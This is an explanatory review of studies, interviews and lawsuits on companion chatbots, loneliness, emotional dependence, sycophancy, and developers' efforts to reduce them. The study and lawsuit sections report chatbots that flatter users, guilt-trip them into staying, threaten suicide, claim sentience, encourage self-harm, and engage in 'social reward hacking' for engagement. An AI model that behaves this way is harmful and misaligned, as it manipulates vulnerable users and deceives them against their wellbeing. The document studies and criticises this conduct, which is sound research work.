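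Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways and got different results.

| Measure | Did it predict later chatbot use? | Did chatbot use predict later changes in it? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes, isolated people used chatbots more | Yes, isolation increased |
| Social connection (a broader measure) | Yes, less connected people used chatbots more | No significant decrease |

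The measures of social connection and isolation both support the claim that lonely people turn to chatbots, but only the isolation measure supports the claim that chatbots then make them lonelier. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that a sense of social connection is part of a stable self-image, which a few months of chatting is unlikely to change, while a feeling of isolation can change more easily.

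Measurement error could also explain the difference, especially when isolation is measured with a single question. Suppose two women both rate their isolation as 3 out of 5, but one is usually lonelier than the other and happened to answer on a good day. She is more likely to turn to a chatbot, and also more likely to answer 4 next time. Her increase could be attributed to the chatbot even if the chatbot had no effect.

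Folk and Dunn also asked about major events, such as moving house or a break-up, that might make someone lonely and lead them to use a chatbot. These events did not predict more chatbot use later, so they are unlikely to explain the result. A slower change, such as a friendship fading over several months, could still explain it. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, and those who dropped out may have fared differently.

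The researchers call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Exploratory analyses are more likely to produce chance findings because researchers don't commit to one decisive test in advance.

### Joining survey answers to Character.AI chats

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for over a month. Of these, 237 also donated chats, a total of 464,687 messages in 4,664 sessions. The team, mostly based at Stanford, later published the study in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

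The team used one language model to summarise each session and another to classify the summary as companionship, entertainment, productivity or curiosity. They then calculated what share of each donor's sessions involved companionship and compared it with that person's well-being score from the survey. The score averaged answers to six questions, including one about loneliness.

The donated chats were useful because participants described their own use inconsistently. When asked their main reason for using chatbots, 11.8% chose companionship, but 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Emotional or social support came up in 80% of the donated sessions, and romantic role-play in 68%. Some of this was probably fiction that users wrote for fun, which an automated classifier can easily mistake for a relationship.

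Donors had to install a browser extension and chose which chats to share. The team adjusted statistically for differences between donors and other participants, but this cannot account for the chats that donors kept private.

The companionship results were similar whichever source the team used. The first two rows compare companionship users with everyone else, and the other rows show the difference for someone one standard deviation above average. The average well-being score was between 4 and 5.

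| Type of use | Difference in well-being score |
|---|---|
| Companionship is the main reason for use | −0.48 |
| User describes the chatbot as a companion | −0.32 |
| Larger share of companionship sessions in donated chats | −0.27 |
| More intensive use, in the full survey | +0.27 |
| More intensive use, among chat donors | −0.08 (not significant) |

People who used Character.AI more intensively had higher well-being in the full survey. But besides time spent and number of chatbots, the intensity scale included questions about how attached people felt to chatbots and how much chatbots were part of their daily lives. Cheerful people may score higher on those questions simply because they express more enthusiasm about things they use.

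### Confiding in a chatbot and having few friends

Character.AI users who sought companionship had lower well-being if they were more willing to confide in chatbots, although confiding in another person usually brings the two closer. At an average level of self-disclosure, people whose main reason for using chatbots was companionship scored 0.28 points lower on well-being than other users. The coefficients imply a gap of 0.66 points at one standard deviation above average and no gap at one standard deviation below. The pattern was not significant when the researchers identified companionship from users' descriptions instead, so it depends on the roughly 130 people who named companionship as their main reason.

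These users may confide more because they are already unhappy. Of the donated chats with high self-disclosure, 61% dealt with emotional distress and 18% with suicidal thoughts. One user recalled being called "bad" by foster parents and asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent". Someone with that history could have low well-being even without using the app.

Participants also said how many relatives and friends they could talk to about private matters. Those whose networks were one standard deviation larger were about 3 percentage points less likely to name companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. This fits the idea that people who lack company turn to chatbots, but the difference is small, and there was no such relationship in the donated chats. Single people were slightly less likely than people with partners to name companionship.

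Using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower well-being about equally among people with small and large social networks. This is evidence against the idea that isolated people are especially vulnerable, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest difference.

The coefficients in the 2025 paper suggest that, among people whose networks were one standard deviation below average, intensive users scored about 0.36 points higher on well-being than average users, compared with 0.14 points higher among people with large networks. Stanford HAI reports the opposite for people with small networks, saying that intensive use went with poor well-being. Zhang and colleagues interpret the same numbers as a sign that heavy chatbot use weakens the benefits of having friends. The numbers could equally mean that intensive use partly makes up for having few friends, or that some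 isolated people feel well enough to enjoy the app.

### The same users a year later

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed up with 1,182 Character.AI users after an average of 12 months. Only 439 answered, mostly because the others had stopped using the recruitment website. Happier people and more intensive users were less likely to answer, so the team again adjusted for who was missing.

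Intensive use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later, after the team accounted for people's initial well-being and their use at follow-up. The researchers instead emphasise a tiny indirect link of −0.03 standard deviations: intensive users tended to remain intensive users, and those using chatbots intensively at follow-up had lower well-being. Intensive users at follow-up also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for a difference in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations.

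Although the study ran for a year, these indirect links depend on three things the team measured in the same follow-up survey: current chatbot use, time spent with people and current well-being. A woman who became depressed a month before that survey might chat more, see fewer friends and feel worse, all because of her depression. This is confounding, in which a third factor influences both the supposed cause and effect. As in the MIT and OpenAI trial, adjusting for how people felt at the start would not remove it.

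Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (a coefficient of −0.10) and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they could use AI again (−0.16).

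This is good evidence that AI assistants can displace human contact, but it does not show that flattery plays a part. Most participants (84%) used AI mainly for productivity, and some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. Participants also knew which group they were in, so those who expected a break from AI to do them good may have reported feeling better. Someone who relies on Replika for comfort could react quite differently to losing it.

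### Similar use, different loneliness

*The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025), which reports the survey of companion chatbot users described earlier, found no significant link between session length and loneliness after adjusting for other factors. These included problematic use, such as feeling bad when unable to chat, and the size of people's social networks. But if long sessions make people lonelier by causing problematic use or displacing friends, adjusting for those factors hides part of the harm. The study did find a small indirect link between longer sessions and loneliness through problematic use (0.018 standard deviations). However, all the answers came from one survey, so problematic use might be a result of loneliness instead of a cause.

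Their seven groups of users combined loneliness and chatbot use in different ways.

| Type of user | Share | Loneliness | Chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate | 23% | Low | Average |
| Fulfilled dependent | 18% | Below average | High |
| Lonely light | 15% | High | Average |
| Lonely moderate | 14% | High | Average |
| AI-wary light | 12% | Low | Low to average |
| Socially challenged frequent | 11% | High | Average frequency, short sessions |
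| Disengaged light | 8% | Average | Low |

The "fulfilled dependent" and "lonely moderate" users had the highest scores for problematic use. The fulfilled users had adequate social lives and said chatbots had improved their dealings with people, but the lonely users had little social contact and preferred chatbots to humans. Liu and colleagues conclude that similar patterns of use can lead to very different outcomes.

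The survey cannot show that chatbot use led to either outcome, because the fulfilled users may have had good social lives before they started. The sample was also self-selected, since it included only current users and missed people who tried a chatbot, disliked it and left. The results may therefore make chatbots look better than they are for a typical person who tries one.

The groups also overlap heavily. They scored −0.04 on a standard measure of cluster separation that runs from −1 to 1, so many people fit another group about as well as their own. The categories are useful as descriptions, but a company could not reliably use them to decide which customers need protection.

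### Replika and suicidal thoughts

In 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues published a survey of 1,006 students who had used Replika for at least a month. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), 90% were lonely, a much higher rate than in comparable groups of students. Many used Replika as a friend or therapist. Without being prompted, 30 participants (3%) said Replika had stopped them from having suicidal thoughts.

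The students' reports that Replika eased their suicidal thoughts deserve serious attention. The students knew things about their own lives that no loneliness scale measures, and others may have had similar experiences but not mentioned them because nobody asked directly. But self-reports cannot establish what would have happened without Replika. Suicidal thoughts often come and go, and someone who was talking to Replika when the thoughts eased could naturally credit the chatbot.

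The sample also excludes anyone who stopped using Replika within a month, including people it may have upset. The survey therefore cannot show whether Replika prevents more suicidal crises than it contributes to. It also cannot show that lonely students were more likely to start using Replika, because the researchers measured loneliness after the students had used it for at least a month.

### Could companions widen social inequality?

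In September 2026, Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan argued in *Nature Human Behaviour* that companion chatbots could widen the gap between people with strong relationships and people without them. According to SmarterArticles, the three researchers expect people with friends to use chatbots as a supplement, for example to rehearse a difficult conversation. They think lonely people are more likely to use chatbots as a substitute and may lose social skills through lack of practice. The paper offers a framework for interpreting existing evidence and reports no new data.

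Similar ideas date back to at least 2002, when Robert Kraut, who also worked on the Character.AI surveys, found that internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less support.

In an experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to go ahead with it than people who used AI for an unrelated task. This supports the idea that chatbots can help people use the relationships they have. The man in the earlier example could practise telling Mira that the cancelled dinners hurt him. Such practice would be less useful to someone with no friends.

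*Do AI Companions Make Loneliness Worse?* (Moen, 2026) describes a survey of 1,200 Chinese college students that offers some support for the argument. The students were surveyed three times, about eight weeks apart. Feeling supported by a chatbot predicted lower loneliness in the next survey, but only among students who already had strong support from other people. It also predicted more anxiety about social interaction, which in turn predicted more loneliness.

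In the Character.AI survey, by contrast, companionship use was associated with lower well-being about equally in people with small and large networks. Even if each user suffered the same harm, inequality could still grow if isolated people used companions more, but the survey suggests that this effect would be small. If companionship use caused the entire 0.48-point gap in well-being associated with it, a 3-percentage-point difference in the share of people using chatbots for companionship would add only about 0.014 points to the well-being gap between people whose networks differ by one standard deviation. That gap is already about half a point. This estimate leaves out any tendency for isolated people to join Character.AI.

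Uğuz (2026) argues in *Are AI Companions Creating A Novel Form of Discrimination?* that children, grieving people and isolated people may form strong attachments more easily, which would make their vulnerability profitable for companies that depend on engagement. The Character.AI follow-up gives this idea mixed support. People who came mainly for companionship were no more likely than others to be using chatbots a year later, but they used them more intensively. Heavier use also raises computing costs, so these users are not necessarily more profitable.

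### Companion roles and signs of addiction

The risks may also depend on the chatbot's role. Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and found 8,207 descriptions of interactions with AI companions. They grouped the companions into ten roles, including soulmate, romantic partner, philosopher and coach, and looked for six signs of behavioural addiction in users' accounts.

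Chatbots acting as romantic partners were often linked to changes in mood (38%) and strong attachment (15%). Disruption to daily life, including damage to relationships and personal goals, was more common with chatbots acting as coaches (25%) and guardians (19%). If coach chatbots cause this disruption, regulating only romantic chatbots would miss an important risk.

But people often seek a coach because their lives are already going badly. A student who has stopped attending lectures might ask a chatbot to help her get organised, then mention the chatbot and the missed lectures in the same post. Coaching would then be linked to disruption because the disruption led her to seek a coach.

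The signs of addiction are also open to interpretation. Using a chatbot to improve one's mood counts as a sign, but people use music for that too. Agarwal and colleagues also replaced tolerance, the need for increasing amounts of something, with a category called "attachment to chatbot". But a person can be attached to a chatbot without using it more each month.

The posts are not a representative sample of users' experiences. About 62% came from a single community about Replika, and for Character.AI the researchers included only posts with many more upvotes than downvotes. Dramatic stories may attract more votes than routine ones, and people with nothing unusual to report may never post. Researchers could test whether a role causes problems by asking new users about their work, relationships and mood before they choose a character, then following them over time.

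## Interviews, harm cases and lawsuits

Surveys can miss how a particular person comes to rely on a chatbot, and why they keep using it when it upsets them. Interviews, forum posts and chat histories contain this detail, but the people who provide them are rarely typical users.

### Feeling responsible for a chatbot

For *Too human and not human enough* (2022), Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues read 582 posts about mental health that 500 people wrote on a Reddit forum for Replika users between 2017 and 2021. They identified emotional dependence from accounts of excessive attachment in which the writer wanted to continue with Replika even though it was causing distress, rather than from a questionnaire or diagnosis. Psychologists define dependence on a human partner in much the same way. The researchers usually had only one post from each person, so they could not see how the attachment developed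 or whether it lasted.

Dependence on Replika differed from ordinary overuse of technology because users tried to meet what they saw as the chatbot's needs. One user felt guilty for neglecting Replika and imagined her sitting by the phone. Another felt "extreme guilt" for having "raised" a depressed Replika, but could not delete it because it was their best friend. The app encouraged such feelings with messages claiming that it was lonely, missed the user or had a mental illness. When one person told Replika that they planned to delete it, the chatbot "began to cry". Most users felt guilty even though they recognised that Replika was not human.

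These accounts fit De Freitas's idea that companion apps can exploit people's wish to give care. Unlike the participants in his team's goodbye experiment, some of the forum's users were already deeply attached to their chatbot. The posts cannot show how common such guilt is, because people who deleted the app without feeling guilty had little reason to write about it.

Several people who had been suicidal wrote that Replika had helped them significantly, and one called it a "lifeline". They mostly credited its companionship, not its mental health exercises. Other users posted screenshots in which Replika endorsed self-harm or suicide. Bad experiences appeared in 218 posts and good ones in 144, but the researchers had searched for words such as "depressed" and "suicidal", so this ratio does not apply to users in general. Replika then ran on an early language model combined with scripted dialogue,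 which probably made its replies more erratic than those of current products.

Lonely users generally wrote that they had been lonely before they tried Replika. This supports the claim that lonely people turn to chatbots, though Replika could still have prolonged their loneliness.

Some of the worst distress came from losing access. In late 2020, users who could not afford a subscription lost features that had been free, and some described losing a friend or partner. One accused the developers of "lobotomizing" the friends of lonely people. Users chose the same word when Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*

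### Companions that discourage leaving

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, found similar appeals for care in newer products. They interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with a chatbot as young adults, and 13 also shared excerpts from their chats. Some used companion apps such as Replika and Kindroid, while others used ChatGPT, Claude or Grok.

One man told his ChatGPT-based companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that it was worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he asked what was making it anxious. A woman said her companion kept asking whether she really loved it. Another woman had decided to delete Replika after finishing an exam, but its farewell made her "second-guess everything".

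In the most extreme case, a Character.AI character threatened suicide when a woman tried to break up with it. The threat frightened her and put her off trying another AI relationship. Another user had based the character on a mentally ill figure from a book the woman did not know, so the threat may have come from the character's description rather than from anything the company did to retain users.

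Chen and Hiniker conclude that AI companions "are designed to hold onto their users". Their excerpts are good evidence of what the chatbots wrote, but the researchers had no design documents or training data to show why. They also count some fairly ordinary messages as coaxing, such as one telling a man to enjoy his day and report back that evening. The clearest link to revenue came from a woman whose companion would quarrel with her and block her. She used up her free messages winning him back and then had to pay for more.

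Participants had good reasons for valuing their companions. An autistic man felt understood when his companion described similar trouble with its invented family, and he thought the app was worth $40. A woman travelling alone felt less lonely when hers claimed to know a nearby restaurant, though she knew this was made up.

The same woman turned to her companion more often because she could count on him to agree with her, for example by taking her side against her boyfriend. Another participant sought her companion's judgement more after it assured her that giving up when things got hard was "a very smart thing to do". Both women responded to emotional sycophancy by returning for more. But six of the 16 relationships had ended, four of them within three months, so validation and pleas to stay did not always keep people.

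### Turning to ChatGPT instead of a therapist

*Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 Americans who already used general-purpose chatbots at least once a week for emotional support. The research institute Data & Society led the project, which ran for six months. All 18 gave an initial interview, but only eight kept a four-week diary and eight gave a final interview, so the evidence on how their use changed comes from fewer than half of them.

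Many participants had turned to a chatbot because other help was unavailable or too expensive. One could not afford $200 for therapy, or even an online service's reduced rate. Others had lost their therapist when they moved or changed jobs. Some had friends but did not want to burden them, and one felt judged by people even when those people were not judging. A remote worker with few outside contacts used Claude as a "pseudo friend". Another wished they had a person to talk to instead and would not want anyone else to be in the same position.

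Most interviewees had not set out to find emotional support. They began with tasks such as drafting emails and gradually moved on to personal problems, often without noticing. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that this is the usual route. They also report a result from the 28-day ChatGPT trial by MIT and OpenAI. Among people assigned to discuss personal topics, the preference for talking to a human about personal issues fell by 10.3%, while the preference for talking to an AI rose by 11.6%. Both barely changed among people assigned impersonal topics. The researchers assigned topics at random, so this is better evidence than the interviews that confiding in a chatbot can make people want to do so again. However, the trial measured the preferences people stated, not whom they later confided in.

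The most common complaints in Vecchione and colleagues' study were that the chatbots agreed too readily and kept prolonging conversations. Several people had written standing instructions against "glazing", slang for flattery. One wished the chatbot would "fight with me a little bit more". When the same person told it to stop asking questions, it still sent a final message saying it would not bother them. One woman said its constant questions had made her "spiral worse" until she talked to a human therapist.

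The man with the strongest attachment had built a romantic persona in ChatGPT. He knew she was not real, but his heart still beat faster when he talked to her. When he cut back after months of long sessions, he noticed what he called "a little bit of withdrawal" and considered it an addiction. He also valued the chatbot because it talked through his feelings, while he found that therapists labelled the problem, suggested a few fixes and moved on.

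Vecchione and colleagues blame products that companies have optimised for engagement. The users interviewed suspected this, but their accounts can't establish how OpenAI or Anthropic trained their models. These users kept returning to chatbots whose flattery annoyed them, because the alternatives were worse or cost too much. A company that treated return visits as a measure of approval could easily conclude that they liked being flattered.

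### Chat histories from 19 people who reported harm

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined much more serious cases. The Stanford-led team collected 391,562 messages from the chat histories of 19 people who, they or their families said, had suffered psychological harm. Some came through a support group and others through journalists. Where the model was known, it was usually GPT-4o. All 19 had expressed delusional beliefs, such as that they had discovered faster-than-light travel or that the chatbot was conscious, and one died by suicide.

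A language model checked every message for 28 features, including six forms of sycophancy. The paper's main results report at least one form in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, although its introduction gives more than 80%. This broad category includes praise or encouragement, found in 65% of messages, and restatements of what the user had said, found in 36%, though good listeners also restate what they hear.

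A more worrying form of sycophancy was telling users that they or their ideas had historic or cosmic importance. The language model flagged this in 37.5% of the chatbots' messages. The true share may be much lower, because people who checked a sample of 20 messages agreed with only 4 of the 13 that the model had flagged. Its labels for romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more accurate.

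The chatbots tended to return users' affection and often reinforced the belief that they could feel it. In 15 of the 19 histories, the user expressed romantic interest in the chatbot at least five times. After such a message, the odds that the chatbot would express romantic interest within the next three messages were 7.4 times as high as usual, and the odds that it would claim or imply that it was sentient were 3.9 times as high.

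Conversations also continued more than twice as long after a romantic message, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages at a similar point. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that romance may have kept people talking, or that people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to express love. Their analysis cannot separate the two explanations.

The chatbots responded inconsistently to people in crisis. Researchers confirmed that users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. Only three people wrote more than four such messages each, so these percentages depend heavily on a few conversations.

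Sixteen of the 19 people said at least five times that they felt alone, misunderstood or cut off from others. Loneliness may have made them more vulnerable, but the delusions may also have isolated them. Five mentions is also few for someone who has written thousands of messages.

These percentages don't estimate the risk to ordinary users, because Moore and colleagues sought out people who reported harm, then left out histories with no sign of delusions. The study would look the same whether 19 people in a million had such an experience or 19 in a thousand. The two longest histories also contain almost half of all the messages. The study has no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, so nobody can tell whether the chatbots flattered these 19 people more than other users.

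*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) is a larger collection with the same limitation. Researchers judged that 102 of its 185 first-hand and second-hand reports (55%) involved delusions, but this percentage does not show how common delusions are among users. Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations is a better guide to frequency because it did not start from people who reported harm.

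### Families' lawsuits

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), she alleged that the chatbots had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts.

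Garcia argued that the app was a defectively designed product. Her objections included weak age checks, inadequate warnings and characters that presented themselves as real people. These were choices the company made about the whole app, so the case did not have to depend on whether one particular message caused the death.

Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed, writing that she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She did accept that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

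The ruling did not establish what happened to Garcia's son. When a court decides whether to dismiss a case this early, it assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the app's design had contributed to the deaths and injuries, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling on speech. The settlements are weak evidence about what caused the harm, because companies settle for many reasons, including to avoid legal costs and bad publicity.

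OpenAI faces similar claims. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued the company in August 2025. According to Shi and colleagues, the family told the US Senate that ChatGPT had gradually come to present itself as his closest confidant. In one message, it claimed to have seen thoughts and fears that he had hidden from his brother. OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam's death and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline and still encourage someone to confide only in it.

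### States' lawsuits

States can sue over business practices without representing a particular family. In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character.AI's parent company and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the researcher who studies companion apps). The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company promised safety while designing characters to attract children and putting engagement ahead of their well-being. It also alleges that children could get around the ban on open-ended chat by entering a false date of birth.

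Kentucky argues that the founders knew the risks because they had worked at Google, which had held back a similar chatbot, LaMDA, over safety concerns. The state also quotes a 2023 interview in which Shazeer described wanting to "launch as fast as we can". The quotation supports the claim that the founders were in a hurry, but it is much weaker evidence that they wanted users to become dependent.

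Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) reports that Kentucky brought five counts and is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation. The outlet found no court ruling on the allegations in the documents it reviewed.

Pennsylvania's Department of State, which oversees professional licensing, brought a narrower case over characters that allegedly posed as licensed medical professionals. It depends mainly on what the characters claimed to be, so a court can decide it without settling whether chatbots make people lonely or dependent.

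After Garcia sued, several other states, including Illinois, investigated Character.AI and said they had identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. When the company filed for bankruptcy, a coalition of attorneys general told the court that the company had marketed the app as harmless despite knowing of serious risks. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that the coalition's filing reserved the states' right to object to a sale and was not a lawsuit. The states' claims about what the company knew therefore remain allegations.

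In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, each in its own state, over alleged harm to children and adults who used ChatGPT, according to *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026). If the cases continue, the states could demand internal emails, test results and design records, which interviews with users cannot provide.

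## Design changes meant to reduce flattery and dependence

To reduce flattery and dependence, developers can change what they train a chatbot to do, how it replies, how they test it, or the app around it. Several of these changes clearly alter what chatbots write, but few researchers have tested whether users are better off as a result.

### Training for long-term well-being

Training a chatbot on hearts, thumbs-up clicks and further messages teaches it what pleases people straight away, because these signals reach the developer within minutes. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues warn in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) that this can lead to "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, an AI system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so it can clean up more mess. In the social version, a chatbot's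 social cues shape what users want and believe in ways that raise its ratings or lengthen conversations but harm the users' long-term well-being.

Developers usually treat people's preferences as fixed and their feedback as a fair report of whether the AI met them, but a close relationship with the AI can change those preferences and bias the feedback. After months with a flattering chatbot, a user may want more flattery than at the start and may rate its replies generously because they have grown fond of it. Socioaffective alignment means aligning an AI system with human goals while accounting for how the user and the system influence each other.

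Kirk and colleagues describe three conflicts that a developer would have to settle. A user may want comfort now but benefit more from a challenge. Advice can help people decide for themselves or gradually replace their judgement. A companion can relieve loneliness but also draw someone away from other people. The paper is conceptual. It reports no trial and gives no formula for weighing these goals against each other.

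A company that adopted the idea would need to measure users' loneliness and contact with other people before they first opened the app and again after several months, to tell whether the app had changed either. It should also check how people cope during a week or two without the chatbot, since dependence is easiest to see then. Kirk and colleagues would also ask whether users approve of the chatbot's influence once they understand it.

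Such measurements are hard to use as a direct training signal. Chai could label every reply by whether the user continued, but a survey after three months gives one result for thousands of replies. It is more practical to assign new users at random to two versions of a chatbot and keep the version whose users do better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations, a company needs roughly

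$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people per version. That is 400 people for a difference of 0.2 and 6,400 for a difference of 0.05. OpenAI could easily find that many, but it would have to wait months before each release, and people who had stopped using the app might not answer.

A well-being score might also miss the problem. In the month-long steering trial, relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, but it made people sadder to lose the chatbot. A company that measured only health would have had no reason to prefer the more formal version.

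### Teaching a chatbot to flatter less

Developers can reduce sycophancy by penalising unearned agreement during training, as Shapira and colleagues proposed, or by steering the model's internal activity. In the model used for the month-long trial, the steering setting that produced the least sycophancy also made replies cold and formal. Pulipaka and colleagues avoided this coldness with written instructions to be both honest and proportionately warm. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data is less dependable and backfired in one experiment with simulated users.

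OpenAI has published the most figures on emotional reliance. For an update to GPT-5 on 3 October 2025, it wrote guides to good and bad responses, and more than 170 clinicians helped by writing model answers or rating the chatbot's replies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an example in which a user prefers talking to AI over real people. ChatGPT answers that it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them", and asks what makes talking to it feel easier.

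| How OpenAI measured emotional reliance | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from real conversations | GPT-5 in August 2025 | About 80% fewer undesired replies |
| Automated grading of difficult conversations | GPT-5 in August 2025 | Acceptable replies rose from 50.7% to 97.6% |
| Clinicians' ratings of 507 replies | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |

The automated result probably overstates the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the test around cases its existing models handled badly, and almost any new model should do better on those. The clinicians found less improvement, still rating replies as undesired more than half as often as they had for GPT-4o. They also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

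Measured progress depends heavily on the test used. After launching GPT-5 in August, OpenAI said the model had made meaningful progress in reducing unhealthy emotional reliance. When the company later ran its new test on the August version, about half the replies failed.

OpenAI now also uses simulated users who press the chatbot over a long conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports the share of replies that complied with its policy on emotional reliance:

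| Model | Acceptable replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 96.3% |

The drop for GPT-5.5 was not statistically significant, and OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tested the model with real users. But even when failures are rare, the chance of encountering one grows with the length of the conversation. If each reply failed independently, a conversation with 20 replies would contain at least one failure about 10% of the time at GPT-5.3's rate and 53% at GPT-5.5's. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so the true shares are likely lower. Newer models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT that August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026).

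OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. For users it believes are under 18, OpenAI also trains the model not to engage in romantic role-play or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult tests of emotional reliance for this age group.

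All these figures describe replies. They do not show whether anyone became less dependent on ChatGPT or spent more time with friends.

### How a companionship benchmark scores a reply

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built *INTIMA*, a companionship benchmark that gives different chatbots the same 368 messages so that researchers can compare their replies. The team identified behaviours such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people in 53 Reddit posts by ChatGPT users, then had three language models write messages that showed each behaviour.

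Another model, Qwen-3, rates each reply as low, medium or high on several traits. Four strengthen the user's bond with the AI: sycophancy, human-like expression, attempts to keep the user talking, and presenting the AI as better than people. Another four maintain a boundary: directing the user to other people, recommending a professional, explaining the limits of a program, and declining a human role.

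In one of the benchmark's test messages, the user thanks the chatbot and says "you're the only one who truly understands me". OpenAI's o3-mini reinforced the bond by replying that it was "here anytime", but it also maintained a boundary by saying that the user deserved support from people around them. The benchmark records both behaviors, so a reply can score highly on each.

All four models that Kaffee and colleagues tested reinforced their bond with users more than they maintained boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to decline a human role when users expressed love or friendship, but it set few boundaries when they disclosed grief, loneliness or mental health problems. o3-mini set more boundaries with these users. The researchers conclude that boundaries weaken as users become more vulnerable, but o3-mini's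 results do not fit that pattern well.

INTIMA's labels also depend on debatable judgements. A follow-up question can count as an attempt to keep the user talking, although Chu and colleagues think such questions may help distressed people. OpenAI's example answer to the user who prefers AI includes an offer to "be here anytime" and ends with a question, so it might count as reinforcing the bond even though clinicians helped shape the work. Longer replies are also more likely to show any of the traits.

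*Beyond Small Talk* (2026) replaced the single AI judge with three and used the majority rating. All three gave different ratings on the three-point scale in only about 1.57% of cases, but that figure does not include cases where one judge disagreed with the other two. Even perfect agreement would not show that a chatbot with more boundaries makes people less dependent. To find out, researchers would have to follow users of chatbots with different scores.

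### Detecting over-reliance in conversations

A detector checks what the user writes for warning signs, whereas a benchmark tests the chatbot. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines 14 such signs, including deferring to the chatbot's judgement, distress after a conflict with it and claims that nobody else can meet the user's needs. It separates these signs from 35 kinds of harm, because someone can rely heavily on a chatbot without being harmed.

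Annotators read 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. At least one sign of over-reliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but visible harm linked to the chatbot appeared in only 10.5%. Five conversations contained about 61% of the messages with signs of over-reliance.

Some of the signs of reliance are ordinary. Talking about one's private life and treating the chatbot as a real companion together made up 62% of all instances. Another sign is feeling less alone, which is what the makers of companion apps promise. The link between reliance and harm also comes partly from the definitions, because "emotional dependence" counts as a sign of reliance and "dependency" counts as a harm.

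Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether three open language models could find the signs automatically. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that truly show the sign) with recall (the share of true cases that the detector flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For 12 of the 14 signs, at least one version of the detector scored 0.70 or more. The detector found no cases of the other two, which were compulsively returning to the chatbot and feeling no need to talk to anyone else. These are among the most worrying signs, but they appeared only six times in total. Some high scores also depend on very few people. The detector found every instance of feeling less alone, but there were just seven, from four conversations.

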